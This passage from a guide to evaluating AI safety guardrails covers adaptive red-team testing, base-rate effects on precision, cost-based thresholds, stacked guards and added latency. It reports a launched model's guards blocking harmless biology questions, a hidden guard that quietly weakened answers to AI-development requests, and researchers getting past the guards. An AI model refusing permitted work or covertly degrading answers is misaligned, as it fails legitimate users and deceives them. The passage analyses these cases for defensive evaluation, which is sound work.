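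5. Have a person or a language model revise one attack per outcome for six rounds, using four of the eight requests. That takes 120 runs for each guard. Then try the best attack for each outcome on the 20 cases held back, with and without the guard.
6. Give one skilled person a day to beat the guard by any means the real service would allow, and record how long the first success takes.
7. Try every successful attack on the other guards. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the effort on the guard that seems strongest.

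Twenty cases can expose a bad guard but are too few to rank two good ones. Even if no attack succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 15%, by the rule of three. Whenever the vendor updates the guard, the buyer should rerun the successful attacks and revise them for a few more rounds, since the update may block only the old wording.

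## How should missed attacks be weighed against false blocks?

Attacks are probably a small share of the messages that most services receive, so false blocks matter more than test results suggest. Take a large shop whose assistant receives a million requests a day, one in 1,000 of which is an attack. The shop's guard has a recall of 90% and a false-block rate of 1%, which gives these daily results:

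| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attacks | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 legitimate requests | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 blocked requests are attacks, a precision of about 8%. The guard blocks 11 legitimate customer requests for every attack it stops. If half the requests in a test set were attacks, the same guard would have a precision of 99%.

### The base-rate fallacy

If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-block rate, then

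precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

When attacks are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-block rate. Raising the shop's recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 8% to 9%. Cutting its false-block rate from 1% to 0.05% would increase precision from 8% to 64%.

Ignoring the base rate when interpreting an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In Axelsson's example, a small office network has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in 100,000. Axelsson concluded that such a detector is limited by how well it suppresses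 false alarms rather than how well it recognises intrusions.

Published tests of guards rarely account for how common attacks will be in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, did vary it. The best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on the standard test, but its precision would be 89% if one prompt in ten were an attack and 7% if one in 1,000 were.

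Precision also depends on how suspicious the legitimate requests look. At a 2% attack rate, one detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested would have a precision of 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all looked suspicious.

An operator can raise the base rate by checking fewer kinds of request. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns impersonation, recommends limiting some checks to high-value decisions. If the shop's guard checked only refund requests, and one in 50 of them was an attack, its precision would be about 65%.

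### Thresholds and the curve

An ROC curve plots a guard's recall against its false-block rate at every threshold. It runs from 0% on both, where the guard blocks nothing, to 100% on both, where it blocks everything. Blocking at random gives a straight diagonal line between those points, while a good guard's curve rises steeply at the left, where false blocks are rare.

The default threshold may be a bad one. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores every bad case 0.40 and every good case 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would catch every bad case without blocking any good ones, but the usual default of 0.50 would catch nothing.

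Comparing two guards at their default thresholds therefore partly compares the defaults. It is fairer to set both guards to the same false-block rate, such as 1%, and compare their recall. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, did this for 15 injection detectors, using the text that tools return to agents in the AgentDojo benchmark. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the injections but also flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs. At a false-block rate of 1%, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of the injections, while Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% and a detector from Horizon-Labs caught 82.2%.

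AUC can hide this kind of failure because it summarises the whole curve in one number, including false-block rates that no operator would accept. When Liu gave Sheltron, a small detector, the user's request as an additional input, its AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its recall at a 1% false-block rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

The 1% has to be measured on the kind of text the service handles. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages in Liu's tests but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. Liu also chose each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to report the result, which makes the detectors look better than they are. A buyer should set the threshold on one sample of the service's own traffic, check it on another, and repeat the check when the service changes. In one of Abbasi and colleagues' experiments, a detector's false-block rate was 12% to 32% on familiar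 kinds of work and 50% to 72% on new kinds with new tools.

### Where accuracy and F1 mislead

The shop's guard gives the right verdict on 99.0% of requests. With no guard, the shop would handle 99.9% of them correctly, because it would allow every legitimate request and miss only the 1,000 attacks. The shop therefore can't use accuracy to decide whether to install the guard.

F1 avoids that problem because it ignores correct passes, but it still depends on the share of attacks in the test. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares its own guardrail system with Llama Guard 4 on more than 1,400 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts. The table shows F1 and precision at two base rates, calculated from the paper's recall and false-block rates with ChatGLM3-6B as the protected model.

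| | GuardrailAgent | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 93.9% | 72.0% |
| False-block rate | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| F1, half attacks | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| F1, one attack in 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Precision, one attack in 1,000 | 5.5% | 42% |

GuardrailAgent has a better F1 than Llama Guard on a balanced test but a far worse one when attacks are rare. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Llama Guard's 0.1% false-block rate comes from a single prompt in 1,000, and the true rate could be nearly 0.5%. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, so real customers may trigger more false blocks in both systems.

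Chang and colleagues report a different version of F1, which averages the scores for attacks and harmless prompts, weighted by the number of each. This version is even less informative when attacks are rare. With one attack in every 1,000 prompts, a guard that blocked nothing would score above 0.99.

F1 is also a poor guide to choosing a threshold. PIDS-Bench trained one model five times, changing only the random starting point, and picked the threshold with the highest F1 each time. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, because F1 barely changed over much of that range.

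One advantage of precision is that it ranks tools in the same order whatever the base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, notes that this is because the order depends on the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate. But the guard with the highest precision may not be the best one to buy, because the choice also depends on how much harm each missed attack and each false block does. At a million requests a day, GuardrailAgent would stop 219 more attacks than Llama Guard and turn away about 15,000 more customers.

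### What each mistake costs

Let p be the probability that a particular request is an attack. Let C_miss be the cost of letting an attack through, and C_block the cost of blocking a legitimate request. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

Suppose the guard protects customers' addresses. A leaked address costs the shop £400 in compensation and staff time, and a false block costs £2 because the customer has to phone instead. A missed attack costs 200 times as much as a false block, so the shop should block any request with more than a 1 in 201 chance (about 0.5%) of being an attack.

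The rule against mocking competitors is different. If a rude joke about a rival harms the shop about as much as refusing an innocent question, the shop should block a message only when it is more likely than not to be an attack.

The costs also determine which threshold is best. Suppose a higher threshold would reduce the guard's recall from 90% to 70% and its false-block rate from 1% to 0.05%. The daily costs in this table are in units of one false block.

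| | Missed attacks | False blocks | Cost if a miss costs 200 | Cost if a miss costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 1,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| High threshold | 300 | 500 | 60,500 | 800 |
| Low threshold | 100 | 9,990 | 29,990 | 10,090 |

For addresses, the low threshold does the least total harm even though 92% of its blocks are mistakes, but for jokes it does ten times as much harm as having no guard. Moving from the high threshold to the low one blocks about 9,690 more requests, of which 200, or about 2%, are attacks. That share is well above the 0.5% needed to justify the move for addresses and well below the 50% needed for jokes. By the same method, GuardrailAgent is a better choice than Llama Guard 4 only if a miss is more than about 68 times as harmful as a false block.

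### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule needs a real probability, and a guard's score may not be one. A score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the requests that score 0.9 are attacks. Calibration on a test with equal numbers of attacks and legitimate requests doesn't carry over to real traffic. On that test, a score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the request is an attack. If real traffic has one attack for every 999 legitimate requests, the odds fall to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The right threshold for that guard's score would then be about 0.83 for addresses and 0.999 for jokes. This conversion assumes that the attacks and legitimate requests in the test resemble the real ones.

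Recalibration can't fix a guard that ranks harmless requests above attacks. PIDS-Bench recalibrated its best detector with a standard method, which halved the average gap between the detector's scores and the true frequency of attacks. The detector still blocked 38% of the hard harmless prompts, because the method never moves a score across 0.5. In one training run, 32% of those prompts scored at least 0.9.

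A buyer without calibrated scores can still choose a threshold by measuring recall and the false-block rate at several settings, then calculating the total cost at each one, as in the table above.

### Responses other than a block

Blocking often does more harm than any other response to a false alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that in computer networks, acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that wait before acting. A guardrail system can also respond in several other ways.

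A guardrail can warn the user and let the task continue. A warning helps when the user is the likely victim, as when an e-mail contains hidden instructions, but it does not stop a user who is the attacker.

A guardrail can redact part of an answer, such as a card number, and deliver the rest. The customer then loses one detail to a false alarm instead of the whole answer.

A guardrail can send a flagged request to a weaker model that has no access to tools or lacks dangerous knowledge. Legitimate users still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The operator should test attacks on that model too, since it may be easier to fool.

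It can also ask a person to decide, but this works only if there are few alarms. If each of the shop's 10,890 daily alarms took a minute to review, the shop would need about 23 people working eight-hour shifts, and 11 of every 12 alarms would be false. Axelsson cites studies of industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before it is wrong that often. Low precision therefore does more damage when people review the alarms, because they may start approving everything.

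The cost rule also applies to these options. Suppose the shop can ask a customer for a code sent to their e-mail address, which costs 20p in lost patience and stops 80% of attempts to get someone else's address. With the earlier costs of £2 and £400, the cheapest choice is to allow the request when the probability of an attack is below about 0.06%, ask for the code when it is between that and about 2.2%, and block the request when it is higher. The shop would then block fewer customers than under the simple rule, which blocks everything above 0.5%.

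### Several guards and many messages

If a request has to pass four guards, and each wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests, together they can block up to 4% of them. The total is 3.9% if the guards' errors are independent, and only 1% if all four block the same requests.

A false-block rate that looks small in a vendor's report also adds up over a conversation. If a guard wrongly blocks 0.5% of messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 20 messages is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%.

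Errors in real use are rarely independent. Liu measured the share of harmless tool outputs that each detector flagged and the share of tasks in which it flagged at least one. If the system drops a flagged output, the agent can't finish its task, and if the system asks a person, the user has to wait. The "predicted" column below assumes that errors are independent and that every task has the average number of outputs, which is 3.5 in AgentDojo and 2.3 in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service.

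| Detector and benchmark | Outputs wrongly flagged | Tasks stopped, predicted | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1, AgentDojo | 3.5% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v1, τ-bench | 5.1% | 11.2% | 6.8% |
| PIGuard, τ-bench | 11.0% | 23.2% | 20.9% |

The prediction is close in two rows and too high in the other two, where the false alarms were concentrated in fewer tasks. The calculation is good enough for a first estimate, but a buyer should count interrupted sessions directly.

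Adding a guard reduces missed attacks only if it catches some that the other guards miss. Two guards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, and 10% if they missed the same attacks. Chang and colleagues tested this with GuardrailAgent. Its input guard compares each prompt with known jailbreaks and with summaries of attack techniques, and its output guard compares each answer with known harmful answers. To test the output guards fairly, they used only jailbreaks that had led the unguarded model to give a harmful answer.

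| | Missed at input | Share of those caught at output | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |

In all three systems, the output guard caught less than a sixth of the attacks that got past the input guard. GuardrailAgent's output guard raised the system's overall recall by only about two percentage points, and the system still missed 11.5% of attacks. If the output guard had caught the remaining attacks at the same rate as the input guard caught all attacks, the system would have missed 1.9%.

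These figures don't show whether the output guards are weak in general or fail on the same attacks as the input guards. Both are plausible. Llama Guard uses the same model for both checks, which could make them miss the same attacks. To find out, a tester can run each guard alone on every attack and count the attacks that both miss. If that number is close to the smaller of the two guards' miss totals, the guard that misses more adds little protection, and the buyer still has to accept its false blocks.

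### When nobody knows the costs

The main objection to these calculations is that the inputs are guesses. Few operators know how many of their requests are attacks, and the cost of an angry customer or a leaked address is hard to estimate. Axelsson acknowledged that the base rates in the intrusion paper were subjective. Attackers can also change the inputs. When someone publishes a working jailbreak, the base rate rises and recall falls. Thieves also prefer the attacks that cost the shop most.

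The best reply is to test the decision over a range of values. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends a similar approach for precision. For the shop's two thresholds, this table shows which option does the least harm at three base rates, depending on how many false blocks one missed attack is worth.

| Base rate | No guard | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Below 0.07 | 0.07 to 4.7 | Above 4.7 |
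| 1 in 1,000 | Below 0.7 | 0.7 to 47 | Above 47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Below 7 | 7 to 475 | Above 475 |

If the shop believes a leaked address is as bad as 100 to 400 false blocks, and between one request in 100 and one in 1,000 is an attack, the low threshold does the least harm throughout both ranges, so the shop doesn't need better estimates. If a miss is as bad as about ten false blocks, the best threshold depends on how common attacks are, so that rate is worth measuring.

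One way to measure the attack rate is to have people read a random sample of blocked requests. If 41 of 500 are attacks, about 890 of the day's 10,890 blocks are correct. Dividing 890 by the guard's recall of 90% gives about 990 attacks a day, or one request in 1,000. The estimate will be too low if real attacks evade the guard more often than the test attacks did.

For the same reason, the range should include recall. The shop can repeat the calculation with the recall from its adaptive tests, and for a day when attacks are ten times as common as usual. If the best threshold differs on that day, the shop can decide in advance who may change the threshold and when to change it back.

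## What false-block rates do real deployments accept?

Published refusal rates on real traffic range from 0.036% to about 44%. The rates differ partly because the guards protect against very different harms, and partly because companies and researchers count different things.

### Three figures that are easy to confuse

Some false-block rates are measured on harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest is a small, hand-written set of such prompts, and OR-Bench is a much larger set that language models generated. These rates are useful for comparing guards and for checking whether a guard reacts to alarming words instead of their meaning. They don't predict how many customers a guard will wrongly block, because few customers write messages like these.

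The false-block rate on ordinary traffic does predict that, but measuring it takes more work because someone has to read the flagged messages and decide which were legitimate.

Operators can measure the share of all traffic refused just by counting blocks. This share includes correct refusals, so a guard that refuses 0.05% of messages can't wrongly refuse more than 0.05% of them. Operators can check the figure daily for sudden changes, but a rise may mean either that the guard has got worse or that more people are attacking. A low figure doesn't show that the guard works, since a guard that is switched off also refuses nothing.

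Min and colleagues, who ran three guards on encrypted text, measured the first two figures. They used 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a public test set, as ordinary requests and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench as hard benign prompts. The last two columns are averages over six types of attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Guard | Ordinary requests blocked | Hard benign prompts blocked | Guard pass rate | Attack success |
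|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11 (1.4%) | 22 (2.2%) | 38.7% | 7.1% |
| GradSafe | 1 (0.1%) | 2 (0.2%) | 62.3% | 10.8% |
| JBShield | 1 (0.1%) | 0 | 77.0% | 11.0% |

Llama Guard rejected 33 of the 1,805 harmless prompts, GradSafe rejected three, and JBShield rejected one. Min and colleagues attribute the low rates of JBShield and GradSafe to more permissive detection rules, and the attack results support that explanation. JBShield blocked 23% of attacks on average, but attacks succeeded exactly as often as they did with no guard, so the ones it blocked would have failed anyway. A buyer who compared only false blocks would miss this and choose JBShield.

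The difference between Llama Guard's rates on the two sets could be due to chance. The encrypted guards gave different results from their ordinary versions on 0.3% of prompts, which is more than the false-block rates of GradSafe and JBShield, so those two rates are only approximate. Some other guards, including the best detector in PIDS-Bench, wrongly flag hard benign prompts far more often.

### From 44% to 0.05%

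Anthropic has published refusal figures for both generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. A prototype tuned for robustness refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which the researchers considered impractical. They called an improved version's false-positive rate of about 1.74% acceptable. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

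For the paper's chemical-weapons version, the researchers set limits on false blocks in advance, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The thresholds could add no more than 0.5 percentage points of false blocks on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The limit was 5% for single-turn WildChat queries and OR-Bench prompts.

The 0.38-point rise in refusals was small but probably real, although Anthropic reported that it was not statistically significant. It amounts to 19 conversations out of 5,000, and classifiers can only add refusals. If both systems handled the same conversations and the model's own refusals stayed the same, McNemar's test would give a statistic of 19, which is clearly significant.

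It was also much larger for some users than for others. Sharma and colleagues tested the same classifiers on several kinds of chemistry question:

| Test | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.5% |
| 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat | 3.4%, on top of the model's own refusals |
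| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26% |

Among equally robust classifiers, the larger ones generally blocked fewer of the exam questions. This suggests that many of the false blocks happen because small classifiers don't understand advanced chemistry.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the second generation in a shadow deployment, in which a guard checks real traffic but doesn't act on the results. In December 2025 the guard flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They don't report how many of the flagged queries were real attacks.

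They describe this as a large improvement on 0.38%, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 0.38% is a rise in refusals over a sample of conversations, while the newer figure is a share of a month's queries to a different model. In their comparison of systems, a first-generation design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so refusals probably fell by closer to a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but testers found serious weaknesses in them more often.

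The false-block rate that Anthropic considers acceptable has also changed. In the 2025 paper, it accepted 1.74%. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the first generation's practical use had been limited by a refusal rate of 0.38% and the computing power it required. Five months after that, Anthropic released a model with far more false blocks.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable's guards look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a guard flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead (a "fallback") and the user sees a notice.

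Anthropic announced at launch that it had tuned the guards conservatively and that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back. It put fallbacks at fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't a false-block rate because it includes correct blocks, and it can't be compared with the 0.05% of queries because a session can contain any number of queries. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, points out that an agent's session may last hours and include hundreds of tool calls, each of which could trigger a guard.

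Anthropic's Dianne Na Penn told Fortune (2026) that the guards might block some harmless requests at first, and users soon found examples. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling got a fallback at the start of nearly every session, including one where the only input was "hello!". Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that "What is protein?" also triggered a fallback. Silicon Canals described tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which questions about mitochondria and mRNA vaccines did the same.

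*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* (2026), an outside test with no named author, gives a rate, which these anecdotes don't. It covers 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
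| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Maths, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Fable 5 blocked 36% of the questions overall, but that average applies only to this mix of subjects. The write-up emphasizes that Fable 5 blocked school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, more often than virology questions. With 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Even so, by the rule of three, the true block rate for school biology questions like these was probably above 80%.

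On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's guards to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. When Fable returned on 1 July, it had a new guard that blocked this technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that the new guard also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, but didn't say how many more.

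Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked", according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It changed the biology guard in August, rewriting the rules to allow more harmless uses and retraining the guard, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so Anthropic doesn't consider the model usable for professional biology research.

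### Was the wide margin justified?

Anthropic mainly argues that harmful and beneficial biology can look the same. Making a live vaccine, for instance, requires growing the germ it protects against, and a skilled attacker can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. The company therefore added what it calls a safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that the guard still blocks. The margin also weakens jailbreaks, because an attack that gets only slightly past the guard obtains something harmless.

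The company also argues that waiting for a more precise guard would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The broad guard let programmers and other users have it in June, while biologists got answers from Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. This fits the rule from the previous section that it makes sense to block requests with a very small chance of being harmful when a missed attack could be catastrophic and a false block only means a somewhat weaker answer.

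But the rule still requires some chance of harm, and a question about giraffes has almost none. Such blocks look more like a failure to distinguish biology from bioweapons than like caution. They also affected some users much more than others. A programmer gained a better model and rarely saw a fallback, while a biology teacher who chose Fable 5 would have been using Opus 4.8 much of the time.

The August update gives some support to both sides. If the new guard catches as many dangerous requests as the old one, most of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary, but Anthropic took about two months to remove them. The company reports that the new guard still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, which have both beneficial and dangerous applications. But it doesn't report what share of dangerous requests either version catches, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85%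 reduction came from more accurate detection and how much from letting more dangerous requests through.

### Blocks that users couldn't see

The strongest criticism at launch concerned a different guard. Fable 5's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, stated that the model would give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Methods included altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) felt that a tool should either fulfil a request or openly refuse it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned".

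Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible guard takes time to build because it has to be robust to attackers' probing. It said a hidden guard can have a narrower target, so it could release one quickly with very few false positives. Requests of this kind now fall back visibly, as biology requests do. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting such requests.

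Anthropic had estimated that the hidden guard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of traffic and received all the weakened answers, the guard would have affected about 30% of their requests. The real share may be quite different, since AI developers probably send more requests than most customers, but it could still be hundreds of times the 0.03% average.

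A tester who counts refusals will find no false blocks from a guard like this. To detect one, the tester would have to grade the answers and compare them with answers from a model without the guard. It is easier to ask the vendor to state in the contract that every intervention will be visible.

### What the blocks did to benchmark scores

The visible blocks made Fable 5 hard to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how several testing organisations dealt with them. Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index. Artificial Analysis included those answers, so its Fable 5 score combines results from two models. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

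| Vals AI score | With Opus 4.8 answering | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.2% | 55.6% |

The refusals barely affected the overall index, but they moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The drop implies that Fable 5 refused at least 38% of those questions. Anthropic's own apps switch to Opus automatically, but a company that builds on the API, the interface its software uses to call the model, has to set up the fallback itself. A buyer should use the score that matches the planned product.

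Testers could also miss the switch from Fable 5 to Opus. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% when Opus took over, though those tasks may also have been harder.

### Rates for each group of users

A low overall false-block rate can hide a high rate for one profession. Suppose 1% of the messages to a service come from pharmacists, and the guard wrongly blocks 30% of their messages but only 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall false-block rate is then only about 0.4%. A random sample of 3,000 messages would contain only about 30 from pharmacists, so the tester should sample each important group separately.

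A buyer should ask vendors for false-block rates by user group, topic and language. Without data on users' jobs, the topic of a message can serve as a rough substitute. To compare languages, a tester can have the same harmless requests translated and checked by native speakers, so that differences in subject matter don't distort the results. It also helps to count how many users are blocked repeatedly, because ten blocks may make the service useless to one person but would be a nuisance if spread over ten people.

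A vendor's false-block rate also depends on what the vendor counts as a false block. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates in September 2026. The same page advises against using Fable for professional biology research because so many requests will fall back to another model. Both statements can be true if Anthropic, whose policy covers all dual-use work, counts a block on legitimate virology as correct, even though a virologist would call it false.

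### After the block

The harm a false block does depends partly on what happens next. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and the name of the model that wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one false block can affect many later answers. Switching back may not work while the flagged message is still in the conversation, although editing that message often helps. The guards also check files, search results and stored memories, so the user may not know what caused the block.

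In the API, by contrast, a blocked request returns the code for a successful response unless the customer has set up fallbacks, with the refusal recorded in a separate field. Software that checks only the code could show its user an empty answer. The outside test in June, which used Claude Code, recorded blocks as errors, which can halt an agent's work.

Users can report a mistaken block, which may improve the guard later but doesn't get the blocked question answered. People who do defensive security work can apply for a verification programme that covers Opus. An appeal matters most when no other model can do the job.

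A block can also cost the customer money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development guards refuse before any answer begins, to discourage coordinated attacks on those guards. It doesn't charge for such early refusals in other categories. If Opus, a weaker model, then answers, the customer pays for that answer separately, less a credit for reprocessing the conversation. A biologist whose request is refused by mistake may therefore pay for both the refusal and Opus's answer.

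A buyer can test all this by collecting about 20 harmless requests that the guard blocks and sending them as an ordinary customer would. For each one, the buyer should record whether the notice gives a reason, whether a reworded request gets through, how long an appeal takes, whether the customer finishes the task, and what appears on the bill.

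## How is the added delay measured?

A guard can delay responses to all customers, while a false block affects only some. Added latency is the guarded system's response time minus the unguarded system's on the same requests. Wang and colleagues use this definition and average the times over all requests.

### Why the vendor's number is different

Vendors may instead quote processing time, which is how long the guard's own computer takes to reach a verdict. The customer often waits longer because the text has to travel to the guard and back, it may queue behind other requests, and the application may have to resend it if the first attempt fails. If a check takes 30 milliseconds (ms), the network trip 50 ms and the queue 30 ms, the guard adds 110 ms. The added latency can also be shorter than the processing time, because some guards run at the same time as the model.

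Retries can turn an error into a very long delay. *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, a blog post by zihaoliu about tests run in March 2026, says NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit finished without errors because of retries. The settings allowed five retries with a 30-second backoff (a pause before trying again), so a customer whose request needed a retry might have given up before getting a response.

An average can hide slow requests, so testers should also report percentiles. Half of all requests are faster than the median, 95% are faster than the 95th percentile, and 99% are faster than the 99th. In a test of 100 requests, the 99th percentile depends on the slowest one or two, so testers need at least 1,000 requests to get a usable figure.

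Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model writes it. For these, time to first token matters as much as total time, because the customer sees an empty screen until the first token arrives. It is also easier to measure precisely. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives the time to first token for 20 requests to GPT-4o through its guardrail software. The standard deviation was 0.12 seconds with streaming and 1.69 seconds without, when the first token arrives only with the finished answer. If repeated runs of the same request vary that much, a tester needs about 2,200 pairs of requests to measure the added delay to within 100 ms without streaming, but only about a dozen with it.

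### Four places to put the check

Suppose the kettle shop's model takes 0.5 seconds to start answering and then writes 100 tokens a second. A 400-token answer is complete after 4.5 seconds. Each check takes 0.3 seconds.

| Arrangement | First text appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Input check before the model | 0.8 s | 4.8 s |
| Input check alongside the model | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |
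| Output check after the full answer | 4.8 s | 4.8 s |
| Output check every 200 tokens, before display | 2.8 s | 4.8 s |
| Output check every 200 tokens, after display | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |

**When the input check runs before the model**, the model starts only after the guard finishes at 0.3 seconds, so everything that follows happens 0.3 seconds later. If the guard blocks the message, the model never runs and the shop doesn't pay for an answer.

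When an **input check runs alongside the model**, both start at once, and the verdict arrives before the model's first word, so the customer notices no delay. If the check took 0.9 seconds, the application would have to hold back the text until then, and the first words would appear 0.4 seconds late. Running both at once is the default in OpenAI's agent software. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the guard blocks the request. If the check is slow enough, the shop's agent could pay a refund before the verdict arrives. OpenAI therefore advises waiting for the check when starting the agent first would be too costly or risky. A guard that masks personal data also has to run first, because it changes the text that the model receives.

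If the guard checks the output after the full answer is written, the model finishes at 4.5 seconds and the guard at 4.8. The total time rises by 0.3 seconds, but the customer sees the first word 4.3 seconds later than without the guard. A vendor could truthfully report either number as the added delay.

To check a streamed answer, the application collects it in chunks and checks each one. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes a default in which each chunk has 200 tokens and the next check repeats the last 50, so that the guard can follow a sentence across the break. In the example, the first chunk is complete at 2.5 seconds and the guard finishes checking it at 2.8. The second is complete at 4.5 seconds and the check finishes at 4.8. With 50-token chunks, the first text would appear at 1.3 seconds, but the guard would have to run eight times instead of twice.

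### What streaming costs in security

An application can also display each chunk before checking it. This removes the delay, but a customer may read part of a forbidden answer before the guard blocks the rest. In the last row of the table, the first words are on screen for 2.3 seconds before the guard finishes checking them. Displaying a rude joke about a competitor for that long might do little harm, but if the shop displays another customer's address, it can't take it back.

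A buyer who times guardrail products from AWS, OpenAI and NVIDIA with their default settings is comparing different levels of protection, because the defaults check text at different points. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that scans each chunk before sending it, and a faster mode that sends text immediately and blocks only what comes after a violation. The faster mode can't mask sensitive information. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default that waits for every check on the full answer, while NVIDIA's default sends each chunk before checking it.

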